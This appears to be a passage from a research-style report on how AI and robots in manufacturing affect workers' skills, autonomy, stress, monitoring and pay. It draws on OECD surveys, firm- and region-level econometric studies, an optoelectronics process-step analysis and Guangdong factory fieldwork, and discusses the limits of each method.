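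"Manufacturing worker" in these surveys means anyone employed by a manufacturer, including accountants, engineers and managers. The OECD also counted people as AI users if they developed AI or managed others who worked with it, and these two groups reported the largest gains in enjoyment.

In the OECD's chapter on job quality, workers in management and professional jobs were more likely than those in production and non-supervisory roles to say that AI had improved their performance. Workers with a university degree were also more likely to say this than those without one. Managers were the most positive about job quality overall. The direction of these differences is clear, but their size within manufacturing is hard to determine because most of the published percentages for the sector combine all occupations.

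An average like this can hide a large gap between office staff and production workers. Suppose 60% of the AI users in manufacturing were managers and office staff, and 72% of them had gained control over the order of their tasks, compared with only 40% of production workers. The overall figure would still be about 59%, as in the survey. The true figures could be closer together or further apart.

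Employers were more likely to say that AI would harm low-skilled and older workers than that it would help them. Almost half thought it would help workers with disabilities, which is consistent with the trials in which projected instructions allowed people with cognitive impairments to assemble complicated products. Their pessimism about low-skilled workers is harder to reconcile with the factories where AI made it possible to hire people without experience. Employers may have been thinking of job losses, or of staff who struggle with computers, rather than of newcomers who could be hired because the jobs had become simpler.

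### Training and consultation

More than half of the workers who used AI had received employer-funded training. These trained workers were more likely than other users to report better performance and working conditions, and *AI and skills* describes training as an investment that "pays off". Lane and colleagues found a similar association where employers had consulted workers.

The evidence does not establish that training causes the better results workers report. Companies that train workers may also pay and treat them better and choose better software. Within a company, managers may train the workers who are most enthusiastic about the technology or have the most to gain from it. These workers would probably report better results even if the training had taught them nothing.

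A small experiment on consultation avoids some of these problems. Researchers working with the OECD built a simulated algorithmic management system and had workers at three German manufacturers try it under different settings. The OECD reports that workers, managers and works council members could then agree on a design they thought would improve job quality while keeping the productivity gains.

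The experiment changed the settings of one system while keeping the underlying technology the same, so it shows that the design matters. It doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary negotiation, where managers might have less time and a stronger interest in cheap labour. The participants also didn't have to work with the system for a year. The results are best understood as evidence that a compromise can exist, as work design theory predicts, not that most firms would find one.

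### Who is missing from the answers

The OECD's survey did not include people who had lost their jobs when their company adopted AI, and this could greatly affect the results. Suppose 100 people worked in a department and 20 lost their jobs because of AI. If 63% of the remaining 80 said that they enjoyed their work more, the survey result would be 63%, even though those workers made up only about half of the original department.

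Moving people within a company causes a similar problem. At the Austrian steel-rod plant, a survey of the new machines' users would have reached only the young recruits, who had never done the old job and couldn't judge how it had changed.

Firms also choose who gets AI. A plant may give an AI maintenance assistant to its most capable technicians first, or put a new inspection system on the line with the worst staff shortage. The experience of these first users may therefore differ from what happens when everyone has to use the tool. Comparing users with non-users does not solve this, because the two groups probably differed before the firm introduced AI.

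The OECD's online panels excluded people without internet access and relied on people willing to answer surveys for money. Pollsters adjusted the answers for age, education, gender and country. This can correct for too many graduates in the sample, but it can't make up for a shortage of night-shift machine operators if those who responded were unusually comfortable with computers.

Respondents may also understand the word "AI" differently. One may think of a vision system, another of a robot that repeats a fixed program, and a third of any new screen. Someone may use a machine with a learned controller every day without knowing that it involves AI. Overcounting and undercounting do not cancel out, because people are probably more likely to notice the systems that change their work the most.

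The meaning of "using AI" has also changed since the 2022 surveys, which took place before ChatGPT was released. In OECD countries with data, the share of businesses using AI rose from about 7% in 2021 to about 20% in 2025. The OECD attributes this increase mainly to general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. A factory worker who reports using AI today may mean a chatbot that explains fault codes, while a worker in 2022 was more likely to mean software built into production equipment.

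### Satisfaction, stress and fear of replacement

Most AI users told the OECD that AI had improved their mental health. In a Japanese survey of more than 10,000 workers, however, Yamamoto (2019) found that people whose employers had adopted AI or planned to do so were both more satisfied with their jobs and more stressed. According to the OECD's summary, these workers reported less routine work but more complex tasks.

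The same change can raise both satisfaction and stress. An inspector who sees only doubtful castings has more interesting work but gets no rest from easy ones. A survey that measured only satisfaction or only stress would make such a change look entirely good or entirely bad. However, Yamamoto's survey was not limited to factory workers. It also counted planned adoption, so some of the stress may have come from expecting AI rather than using it.

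Wei and Li (2022) also found mixed results among Chinese manufacturing workers. Using a 2018 national labour survey, they linked AI to better mental health but also to more overtime. Better working conditions may have outweighed the longer hours. The plants that could afford AI may also have already been cleaner, safer and busier than the rest.

Fear of replacement can affect people whose own jobs have not changed. Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, studied Norwegian survey data from 2016 to 2019, in which about 40% of workers feared that a machine might take over their work. Because unhappy workers may be more inclined to expect the worst, they used the spread of industrial robots across regions and industries to estimate how much of the fear came from automation. Workers with more of this fear were less satisfied with their jobs, and the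 effect was concentrated among the low-skilled.

The study's method assumes that robots affect satisfaction only through fear. If robots also made the work faster or duller, the estimate would wrongly count the effects of those changes as effects of fear. The study is about robots rather than AI, but its finding matters for the OECD results because workers can enjoy a new tool while worrying about what it will lead to.

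In the 2022 OECD survey, three in five workers across the two sectors feared losing their job to AI within ten years, according to the South China Morning Post. BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023) reported that only about 20% were very or extremely worried.

Many manufacturing workers were also pessimistic about pay. 41% expected AI to lower wages over the next ten years, 25% expected no change and only 13% expected a rise. Among workers who developed or maintained AI, 47% expected their own wages to increase. These are forecasts and do not measure AI's actual effect on pay. Few manufacturing workers expected to share in the gains from AI, although most said it had made them better at their jobs.

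### Monitoring and algorithmic management since 2024

More recent surveys have asked about particular software functions instead of letting respondents decide what counts as AI. The OECD questioned managers in six countries about 15 tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% said their firm provided at least one. The figure was between 76% and 81% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and lower in Japan, according to *AI and work*.

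The number of tools varied even more. About three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more, while European firms typically had three to five. Tools for evaluating workers were widespread only in the United States. These differences are some of the best evidence that a country's laws and customs affect how firms use software, because companies everywhere can buy much the same products. But American managers may also be more willing to report such tools.

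These rates are far above the 7% of manufacturing workers who said in 2022 that AI managed them. But the surveys measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that algorithmic management has grown more than tenfold. The newer survey covers firms in many sectors and counts a firm even if it uses only one tool in one department. That tool can be software that follows fixed rules, such as a rota program that no machine operator ever sees.

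Managers mostly thought the tools improved their decisions. They also complained that it was unclear who was accountable for decisions, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that the software did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers have little reason to exaggerate problems with systems they use themselves, so these complaints are more convincing than their praise.

The OECD reports that in the four European countries, 20% of managers thought the software had reduced their need for empathy, 12% thought it had increased it, and most saw no such change. If supervisors come to need less skill in dealing with people, the software used to control workers' jobs would be deskilling part of their supervisors' jobs.

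The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed about 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. More than a third had their working hours monitored digitally, and software automatically allocated working time for roughly a quarter. These figures give a better estimate of how many people are affected than a count of firms does. But digital monitoring of hours can be as mild as a badge scan at the factory gate, which leaves a worker much more privacy than a wrench that times every bolt.

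Some older surveys include questions that would be well suited to studying AI's effects on work. The European Working Conditions Survey, most recently conducted in 2024, has long asked workers whether their pace of work depends on the speed of a machine or the movement of a product. Someone on an assembly line can answer this without knowing whether the machine uses AI. If the share saying yes rose faster in jobs that had gained AI than in similar jobs that had not, that would be fairly good evidence that workers had lost autonomy.

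The UK's Skills and Employment Survey comes closer than any of the AI surveys to measuring skill content. It asks jobholders what qualifications a new recruit would need, how long they trained for that type of work and how long they took to learn to do the job well. Researchers have repeated these questions for decades, most recently in 2024. They have also recorded a decline in employees' control over their tasks since the early 1990s. Much of that decline happened before factories began to use machine learning, so AI cannot explain all of it.

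Repeated surveys usually question different people each time, which makes it hard to tell whether jobs have changed or the mix of jobs has. Following the same production workers for several years would solve this. Researchers could ask them, before and after the plant installs AI, how long a newcomer needs to learn the job, and keep questioning anyone who leaves.

### What the 2026 surveys add

The OECD says it repeated its surveys in 2026 with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, and included more sectors. The first results, on employment, do not point to widespread job losses, but *The employment impact of AI* identifies greater risks for low-skilled workers and people early in their careers.

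Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports that 39% of employers using AI had increased their workforce over the past year and 11% had reduced it. Among employers not using AI, 12% had reduced theirs. Growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI, so these figures do not show that AI protects jobs.

Firms that cut staff because of AI more often paused hiring than dismissed people; 38% only paused hiring, 28% only dismissed staff and 31% did both. Nearly half said that beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. If a plant stops hiring trainee technicians, its current technicians may keep their jobs and skills, but nobody will be learning to replace them. A survey of people in work would not detect this shortage of trainees for years.

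Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI also seems to have become more urgent. In 2026, 16% seriously feared this would happen within the next year, twice the share who knew of such cuts at their own employer. The earlier figure of about 20% referred to the next ten years. The two figures cover different countries and sectors, so the comparison is imprecise, but a similar level of serious worry about a much shorter period suggests that workers feel less secure. The fear was more common among young people and those without secondary education.

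Executives report less change than workers fear. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the OECD's 2022 survey, by contrast, 63% of manufacturing employers said AI had raised workers' productivity.

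One reason for the difference is that only 69% of the firms in the newer survey used AI. Another is that a tool can help ten inspectors without noticeably affecting a company of 2,000. The executives did expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Workers still tend to say that AI helps them. In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work and 47% said the quality of their work had improved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Those who did not get more done most often blamed the time needed to check and correct the results. Spotting the AI's mistakes can be a demanding part of a job, but surveys that measure only output will count it as wasted time.

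These 2026 figures cover many sectors, and office workers probably account for much of the reported AI use. The figures can show whether opinion about AI at work has changed since 2022, but they are weak evidence about factory jobs.

### Consultancy studies

Consultancies also publish research on workers and AI, and it often attracts more attention than official surveys. If a consultancy asked a few dozen frontline workers to keep video diaries about a new AI tool, the diaries might reveal small frustrations that a questionnaire would miss, such as a tablet that nobody can operate with gloves on. They would be a reasonable way to decide what to ask in a larger survey.

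Videos that workers film of themselves on the job would not show how common an experience is. People who agree to take part may be unusually confident or unusually well treated, and employers may influence who takes part and what they say on camera. "Frontline" can also include workers in shops, hospitals and warehouses, which would leave few factory workers in the group. The Siemens inspection trial was also small, but it assigned people at random and measured their accuracy, so it could test a specific claim about heatmaps.

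Consultancies that sell advice on introducing AI also have a commercial reason to find that workers want AI and that companies need help to introduce it well. Their findings may still be true, but readers can't reliably check whether the reported experiences are typical unless the consultancy publishes how it recruited people, all the questions it asked, and the results that were bad for business.

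## Statistical studies of firms, regions and production processes

Surveys about AI are reliable only if respondents know where it is used and what it has changed. Economists can avoid this problem by taking data on the technology from one source and data on jobs from another, then testing whether jobs changed more where the technology was more common. But their records mostly cover employment, pay and schooling rather than what each job requires.

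### What each design compares

The most direct design follows firms before and after they adopt a technology. If employment falls by 6% at plants that install AI and by 2% at similar plants that don't, the estimated effect is a fall of four percentage points. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between plants, such as location, but not of other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. A plant may install inspection cameras because it has won a large contract, and the contract alone would have led it to hire.

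Plants that adopt AI also tend to differ from other plants already. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more common in plants that were larger, used cloud computing and managed production in a structured way, for instance by tracking performance figures. A simple comparison of plants with and without AI would therefore partly measure the effects of being a large, well-run plant.

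Other researchers compare industries or regions by their exposure, meaning how much of the technology their businesses are likely to use. A region with many car plants, for example, has a high exposure to robots. But such a region may also lose jobs to imports, so researchers often add an instrument, a variable that affects how much of the technology people use but has no other connection with the outcome. A common instrument for robots is the number installed by the same industry in other rich countries. If carmakers everywhere buy more robots, it is probably because robots have become better or cheaper, not because of events in one region's labour market. The method can still fail if a worldwide event, such as a slump in car sales, affects both robot purchases and jobs.

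In the third design, researchers study the production process rather than firms' payrolls. They go through a production line step by step and rate what each step requires of the operator. This comes closest to measuring skill content, but it takes so much work that a study can cover only a few firms.

### How an average can hide a simpler job

Suppose a plant has 80 operators with 11 years of schooling and 20 engineers with 16. It installs a learned controller to choose the machine settings. The plant dismisses 40 operators and hires nobody. The remaining operators no longer adjust the machines, so a newcomer can learn the job in half the time, and the plant cuts operators' pay from $22 an hour to $20. Engineers still earn $45 an hour and need 48 months to learn their job.

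| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 80 | 40 |
| Engineers | 20 | 20 |
| Average schooling | 12.0 years | 12.7 years |
| Average hourly pay | $26.60 | $28.33 |
| Time to learn the operator's job | 6 months | 3 months |
| Average learning time, all jobs | 14.4 months | 18 months |

The averages rise because the mix of jobs has changed, as at the hypothetical castings plant. The average learning time there increased by 3.6 months even though the operators' job became simpler. If that job had stayed the same, the operators' departures alone would have raised the average by 5.6 months, to 20 months. The simpler job then lowered it by two months. Economists call the rise the between-job change and the fall the within-job change, and only the within-job change is deskilling.

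Separating the two requires data on what each job involves as well as on who holds it.

### Changes in the tasks of German workers

*AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler, 2024) uses German surveys from 2006, 2012 and 2018 that asked employees which of 17 tasks they performed at work, such as repairing things, checking quality or teaching. To measure exposure to AI, the researchers searched about 7 million European patent documents, identified around 7,000 that involved AI and matched them to the industries likely to use the inventions. A software company's patent on image recognition might therefore count towards the exposure of machinery makers. The researchers then compared people in the same broad occupation, with similar education and age, as their industries became more exposed.

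The researchers divided the tasks into routine, manual and abstract work, with abstract work including research, planning and advising. When exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between industries), routine tasks increased by about one percentage point as a share of all the tasks a person did, and abstract tasks fell by about the same amount. This is a small change. Among workers with ten tasks each, the average shares would shift by one point if one worker in ten exchanged an abstract task for a routine one.

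Most of the change occurred within occupations rather than through some occupations growing and others shrinking. It was stronger in 2018 than in 2006, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

Among the abstract tasks, gathering information, investigating and documenting declined the most. The probability that a worker did this fell by about three percentage points, while monitoring or operating machines and processes became more common. Bainbridge worried about this combination of more monitoring and less investigating. Gathmann and colleagues give the example of a broken machine. The person responsible used to study a handbook or call the service company, but AI can now diagnose the fault.

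It's harder to say whether the jobs became simpler. Gathmann and colleagues describe the additional monitoring as "high-level" routine work because it increased among people who also used a computer. This is weak evidence, since a packer who scans boxes with a tablet also uses a computer. They found better evidence in a similar increase among workers who said their employer did not often prescribe their work down to the last detail. So AI doesn't seem to have created mainly scripted jobs, but counting tasks doesn't measure how difficult each one is.

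Graduates in exposed industries became six percentage points more likely to teach or train others and also did more advising, which made up for the abstract tasks they lost. People without a degree had no similar gains to offset their losses.

The researchers also followed careers from 2004 to 2021 in a 2% sample of social security records. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced workers' time in employment over five years by about 0.5% and their earnings by about 1.2%. Workers without a degree lost about 2.5% of their earnings, whether or not they changed employer. Graduates who stayed with their firm gained about 1.5%.

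None of these figures is an estimate for production workers. The study covers services as well as manufacturing, and its "low-skilled" group contains everyone without a university degree. In Germany that includes toolmakers and maintenance technicians who have completed long apprenticeships, along with shop assistants and office clerks. The patents also show which inventions an industry could use, but not which ones any plant had installed.

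The study also predates the widespread use of language models. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, cite newer evidence from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots changed workers' tasks but had changed wages and hours by less than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Unlike exposed workers in Germany, the Danish workers were more likely to switch occupation. This may be because chatbots are mainly used at desks, while much of the AI in the German patents was for machines and processes.

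### Jobs lost first and gained later

The most detailed recent data on AI in individual plants are American. In their 2025 study of about 28,500 plants, McElheran and colleagues looked for a way around the problem that successful plants may be quicker to adopt AI. Their instrument was whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as something that had prevented or delayed its use. Where managers did not report this problem, plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on an index of AI use. They also produced about 6% less value per worker, or 0.064 in logarithms. Dividing the second number by the first gives the estimated effect of a full standard deviation:

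−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

This is a fall of more than half in labour productivity. The same method gives a 43% fall in employment and a large increase in the number of industrial robots.

These large figures come from small differences. The employment result implies that plants reporting no shortage of AI expertise had only about 4.5% fewer workers than plants reporting one. The calculation multiplies this difference, and any error in it, by twelve. Well-run plants, for instance, may be more likely than badly run ones to notice that they lack AI expertise. In that case, the plants that reported no shortage would be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

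McElheran and colleagues adjusted for management practices and employees' education, which reduces this risk. They also found, reassuringly, that the answer about expertise did not predict productivity in two groups of plants where it did not predict AI use. But they caution that the estimates apply only to plants whose adoption depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. A conventional comparison of all the plants, adjusted for their other characteristics, gives a productivity loss of only 1.3%. The evidence for an initial loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. Some of the lost jobs may also be due to the robots that plants bought along with AI.

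Employment seems to recover later. In a second dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, those with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had about 0.8% higher employment growth over the next four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. This result is less certain because it includes only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects could be less favorable.

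They could not see which workers left or which kind the firms later hired, so some firms may have replaced operators with engineers.

Their closest evidence on the content of shop-floor work concerns management practices. After adopting AI, plants at least 25 years old cut back on structured management compared with younger plants, including having non-managers review performance figures and making employees aware of production targets. The researchers argue that the older plants lost routines that had helped them use frontline workers' knowledge.

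Their argument is plausible, but for these two practices most of the gap comes from increases at younger plants. On the study's scale, the published estimates add up to a fall of 0.11 in reviews by non-managers at old plants and a rise of 0.17 at younger ones. For awareness of targets, they add up to a fall of 0.04 and a rise of 0.25. AI may therefore have given shop-floor workers in younger plants a larger part in monitoring production, although the data don't show whether they could act on what they learned.

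Huo, Ruan and Cui (2024), in *“Machine replacement” or “job creation”*, found a similar pattern in manufacturing across Chinese provinces between 2011 and 2020. As the level of AI development rose, employment first fell and then increased, and low-skilled workers were more likely to lose their jobs. Huo and colleagues interpret the fall as short-term replacement and the increase as long-term job creation. But they related employment to the level of AI rather than to the time since a factory adopted it, and the provinces with the most AI may have been growing for other reasons.

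Chinese researchers disagree about how AI affects demand for workers at different skill levels. In studies cited by Huo and colleagues, Sun and Hou found that demand fell for workers with a middle- or high-school education but rose for the least and the most educated, while Zhu and Li found that AI raised demand for skilled labour and the overall level of skill. The disagreement may come partly from the categories, since a loss in the middle wouldn't show up in a study with only two skill groups. It may also come partly from counting industrial robots as AI, which is common in Chinese studies.

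Results also depend on whether researchers follow firms or workers. Brüll and colleagues cite two papers by James Bessen and co-authors. In the first, firms that automated often saved labour while wages kept growing. In the second, which followed individual workers, many lost their jobs and accumulated large pay losses after their employers spent heavily on automation. Both findings can be right because a firm's average wage covers only the people it still employs.

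Studies of a whole industry can produce different results from studies of individual firms. Firms that buy robots tend to grow, but partly by taking business from competitors, which shrink. Someone who studies only the adopters may therefore conclude that robots create jobs even if the industry as a whole is losing them.

### Robots, autonomy and health

Researchers have studied robots for longer than AI and have linked them more directly to job quality. These results may not apply to AI, however, because Gathmann and colleagues found almost opposite effects when they compared the two technologies. Robots reduced the share of routine tasks by 0.9 percentage points and also reduced workers' likelihood of changing employer, whereas AI increased both.

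In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined 2010, 2015 and 2021 surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries with the number of robots per 10,000 workers in each industry. They used an instrumental variable to reduce bias from other causes, and estimated that doubling the number of robots lowered workers' ratings of their autonomy by 1% and of how meaningful their work was by 0.9%.

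These effects are small, but robot use has grown a great deal. The researchers estimate that if food manufacturers increased their robot use to the level of the car industry, autonomy would fall by 7.5% and meaningfulness by 6.8%. This calculation multiplies the effect of a doubling, so it assumes that each additional robot does the same amount of harm.

The survey covered everyone in an industry, including office staff, but Nikolova and colleagues could distinguish workers by their tasks. The loss of autonomy occurred entirely among workers with repetitive tasks, and the negative effect disappeared for those who worked independently with computers. This is probably because workers who feed a robot have to keep up with it, while those who program it can decide how it works. The loss of meaning was much the same for most groups.

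Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer (2020), in *Does robotization affect job quality?*, compared European regions, using robotization in other developed countries as an instrumental variable. They found that robots made work more intense but had no relevant effect on skills and discretion or the physical environment.

The two studies seem to conflict on autonomy, perhaps because Antón and colleagues studied the years from 1995 to 2005, before most of the robots in the later study arrived. They also treated skills and discretion as one domain, and a combined measure might not change if some workers needed to know more but had less say in their work. A regional comparison may also miss effects on a small group, because most people in a region never work near a robot. Their result is therefore weak evidence that robots left operators' skills unchanged. The finding on intensity is more convincing,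 partly because it fits reports from Italian factories of faster work.

Robots seem to make work safer but may harm mental health. Nikolova and colleagues summarise research by Gihleb and co-authors, who found that robots in the United States reduced workplace injuries but were followed by worse mental health and more deaths related to substance abuse. Gihleb and co-authors found no effect on mental health in Germany. Abeliansky and Beulmann used the same German household survey but found worse mental health in industries where robots had spread, mainly among men and people with routine jobs. They attributed this decline to job insecurity.

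The contrast between the countries is plausible if job loss causes most of the harm. In Germany, robots made workers more likely to stay with their employer, while several US studies have linked robots to falling employment and wages. Death counts also include people who no longer have a job, so they are poor evidence about what it's like to work beside a robot. The fall in injuries is easier to connect with the work itself, because a robot that lifts or welds removes a person from a dangerous task. An inspection camera removes little physical danger, but it could cause the same fear of dismissal.

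### Operators' skills, one process step at a time

Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021), in *Not all technological change is equal*, measured what most of the other researchers had to infer. They studied the manufacture of optoelectronic devices, which use both light and electricity to send and receive information. Manufacturers made devices that did the same job at similar cost, but differed in how much of the work they had automated and in the designs they used. Some assembled a device from many parts, while others consolidated the parts, making several as a single component.

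The researchers collected data on 481 process steps from four firms and used an official US scale from 1 to 7 to rate each step for three skills: controlling equipment, near vision and finger dexterity. On the dexterity scale, putting coins in a parking meter is a 2, attaching small knobs to a stereo is a 4 and assembling a wristwatch is a 6. No step scored above 5. The researchers then used an engineering model to calculate how many operators a plant would need at each skill level to make the same number of devices. They could separate the effects of automation and design by changing only one at a time.

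Automation mostly removed mid-skill jobs. It left simple ones, such as loading and unloading machines, because there was often too little of this work to justify another machine. It also left difficult ones, such as attaching optical fibres, where a worker has to align parts and control the force on them at the same time. After automation, a larger share of operator jobs required high skill, but the number of these jobs fell slightly.

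Consolidation had the opposite effect. Moving from separate parts to a partly consolidated design cut the number of operators from 228 to 160, and the easiest and hardest jobs declined while those of medium difficulty grew. With fewer parts to assemble, the plant no longer needed some of the most delicate work. The remaining steps combined more tasks, and mistakes became more expensive because they could ruin a component with several functions.

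Combemale and colleagues explain both results by assuming that a job requires as much skill as its hardest task. Suppose one operator loads parts (level 1) and positions them (level 3), while another attaches fibres (level 5). If a machine takes over the positioning, the first job drops to level 1 and the second stays the same, leaving jobs only at levels 1 and 5. If a new design instead merges a level 1 step and a level 3 step that different operators used to do, the result is one job at level 3. The outcome depends on how easily a plant can separate the tasks and give them to different workers or machines.

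A plant that automates and redesigns its product at the same time may therefore show little overall change in skill. For near vision, for example, automation removed jobs at levels 2 and 3, while consolidation added them. A researcher with only before-and-after figures for the whole plant would miss both changes. Studies of plants that buy robots along with AI have the same problem.

This is stronger evidence on skill content than the valve makers' answers about which skills had become more important, because it shows how many operators needed each level of skill. But it comes from only four of the 12 firms the researchers approached, and it relies on a model rather than following operators over time. The most consolidated design was not yet on sale. The three skills also leave out fault-finding and knowledge of materials, which are often the hardest parts of an experienced operator's job.

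The limits of the machines in the study, which were mostly conventional, explain part of the result. One expert told the researchers that most gluing systems held the needle at a right angle to the surface, while optical assembly often needed work in three dimensions, so using a person was easier. A robot arm guided by a vision model may be able to do that work. If it could also attach the fibres, the plant would lose its most skilled operator jobs as well as the middle-skill ones, and the remaining operators would mainly load and unload machines.

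## Evidence on exploitation through effort, hours and pay

When a machine takes over the part of a job that few people can do, the remaining workers become easier to replace. Managers may then be able to demand a faster pace, longer hours or lower pay, which is why writers on deskilling often also write about exploitation. They use the word in two technical senses, and a plant can exploit its workers in one sense but hardly at all in the other.

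### Two meanings of exploitation

In the Marxian sense, exploitation is the owner's share of what workers add to a product. The calculation starts with value added, which is what the plant earns from its output after paying for materials and wear on equipment. The rate of exploitation is

(value added − pay) / pay

Suppose an inspector adds $400 of value per shift and earns $200, so the rate of exploitation is 100%. If an AI camera raises the value added to $450 and pay stays the same, the rate rises to 125%.

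In standard economics, a firm exploits workers if it pays them less than their marginal product, the extra revenue it gets from one more hour of their labour. If an hour brings in $30 and the worker earns $24, the gap is $6, or 25% of pay. Firms can maintain such a gap when workers have few other employers to choose from or find it hard to change jobs. In the textbook model, the gap as a share of pay is 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the percentage of its workforce that a firm would eventually lose by cutting pay by 1%. A gap of 25% therefore implies that the firm would lose 4% of its workers after a 1% pay cut. If it would lose 20% after the same cut, the gap would be 5%.

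Neither figure shows whether anyone is working harder. The inspector's value added could rise from $400 to $450 in several ways:

| | Before AI | Less scrap | Fewer pauses | Unpaid extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per shift | $400 | $450 | $450 | $450 |
| Hours per shift | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Minutes of work per hour | 48 | 48 | 54 | 48 |
| Pay per shift | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
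| Marxian rate | 100% | 125% | 125% | 125% |

The rate can also stay the same while work becomes more intense. If the plant with fewer pauses raised pay to $225, its rate would return to 100%, but the inspector would still have lost six minutes of rest an hour. The standard measure doesn't capture intensity either. An hour's marginal product may rise from $30 to $33 because the camera is better or because the inspector is rushing, and at unchanged pay the gap is 37.5% either way.

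Most economists reject the Marxian measure because it credits labour with all the value added, although the owner who bought the camera gave up other uses of the money and risked losing it. By this measure, every profitable firm exploits its workers, however well it treats them. The economist John Roemer, who was sympathetic to Marx, made a more technical objection in 1982. In a profitable economy it takes less than a tonne of steel, directly and indirectly, to make a tonne of steel, so the same arithmetic would show that capitalists exploit steel. Marxists can reply that labour differs from steel because employers have to pressure workers to work harder, which was Braverman's starting point. That difference is a good reason to study effort, but it doesn't make the Marxian measure a good measure of unfairness. It is more useful for describing how a plant divides its value added.

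The standard measure, which compares a worker's pay with their marginal product, is less controversial but harder to calculate. Payslips do not record marginal product, and it is difficult to isolate on an assembly line because many workers contribute to each product. Workers can also receive their full marginal product and still be poor.

### Robots and bargaining power in Guangdong

Some of the most detailed fieldwork comes from Guangdong, a manufacturing province in southern China. In 2014 the city of Dongguan began subsidising firms under a policy called "Replacing Humans with Robots". Most of the machines were industrial robots and automatic tools rather than AI, so these studies are useful mainly for showing what happens to workers' bargaining power when a machine takes over their skill.

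*From ‘Labour Dividend’ to ‘Robot Dividend’* (Huang and Sharif, 2017) compares two groups of workers at a bicycle-helmet factory. Those who cut ventilation holes by hand needed six months to become proficient, finished 15 pieces an hour and earned about 5,000 yuan a month. Those who used a robotic arm learned the job in three days, finished 40 pieces an hour and earned about 4,000 yuan a month. If both groups worked the same hours, pay per piece was 70% lower with the robot. The Marxian rate of exploitation was therefore probably higher, unless the robot's cost absorbed the saving. But the arm did the cutting, so the higher output isn't evidence that its operators worked harder.

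New machinery can quickly weaken the position of skilled workers, as it did at one door factory. After the factory installed a semi-automatic press in 2011, workers on piece rates earned about 8,000 yuan in the first month, up from 6,000. The owner soon began recruiting younger people, and the experienced workers stopped production for about two hours in protest. He offered to settle their wages and let them leave. Most were in their forties and feared they would not find another job, so they went back to work. The owner fined each striker 100 yuan, and the skilled workers later had their pay cut. One of them blamed the defeat partly on a lack of support from other departments.

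Employers also had power over workers through their control of hours. The monthly minimum wage in Dongguan was 1,510 yuan, but average manufacturing pay was 4,062 yuan, and overtime made up most of the difference. A factory that wanted fewer workers could stop offering overtime and wait for people to leave, which avoided severance pay. At the helmet factory, one department shrank from 240 workers to 120 without the manager having to ask anyone to leave. A sudden lack of overtime can therefore be a sign of pressure on workers, as long hours can.

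The clearest evidence of greater effort comes from a Japanese-owned car-seat factory in Guangzhou, which sociologists studied in 2018. Robots had replaced most of its roughly 300 manual welders, many of whom now loaded parts instead. One worker described having to do three other 20-second tasks in the 60 seconds a robot took to weld a part, which left no slack. Welders could previously vary their pace as long as they met the day's target. A man who had worked there for more than ten years said the job was now twice as tiring.

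Pay fell as well. Management tried to withdraw the welders' monthly allowance of 350 yuan for skill and working conditions. The workers on one line stopped work, and the company fired all of them. After a year of union mediation, the former welders kept 120 yuan of the allowance. The factory also began using vocational students and temporary workers at 13 yuan an hour, about the local minimum wage.

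This is the strongest case for a link between deskilling and exploitation, because the same workers lost skilled tasks, pay and control over their pace. The 60-second schedule is more concrete evidence than "twice as tiring", which is one man's estimate. The company had also adopted lean production, so robots were not the only reason for the pressure.

Robots don't always make workers easy to replace. For *Upgrading China through Automation* (Lei, 2022), the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei interviewed 92 officials, managers and workers connected with Guangdong's electronics industry between 2017 and 2019. According to Than (2021), who summarised the study, managers found that robots could not keep up with assembling delicate products that changed often. But they overstated what robots had achieved, because a high-tech reputation helped them get government support. Managers attributed the falling demand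 for labour in Guangdong more to production moving to countries such as Vietnam than to robots. Assemblers' bargaining position may therefore have depended more on whether the factory could move abroad than on robots. Vision-guided robots may since have become better at this kind of assembly.

Some workers also gained skills. In *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"*, Sharif and Huang (2019) found deskilling and displacement in Dongguan, but also cases where firms offered training for more skilled work. More recently, an engineer whose company runs robotic production lines told Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, that manufacturers send workers for retraining after automating, and that some return to new roles. He also said that the workforce on a line always shrinks by about 15%. Huang and Sharif had found much larger reductions of 67% to 85% at the four firms that had figures.

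### Workers who reported lighter work and higher pay

*Little to Lose* (Wu and Sun, 2025) reports much more favourable results from a survey of more than 2,400 production workers in 19 Guangdong cities. Wu and Sun asked workers who had experienced automation how it had affected them.

| Effect | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 28% higher | 7% lower |
| Labour intensity | 63% lower | 5% higher |
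| Danger | 54% lower | 7% higher |
| Work environment | 45% better | 4% worse |
| Interest of the job | 35% more stimulating | 9% more monotonous |

These results are the best evidence against the view that automation usually made Chinese factory work harsher. They cover many more plants than the fieldwork. The finding on danger also fits evidence from other countries that robots reduce injuries. Workers told Wu and Sun that driverless carts had greatly reduced tiring lifting.

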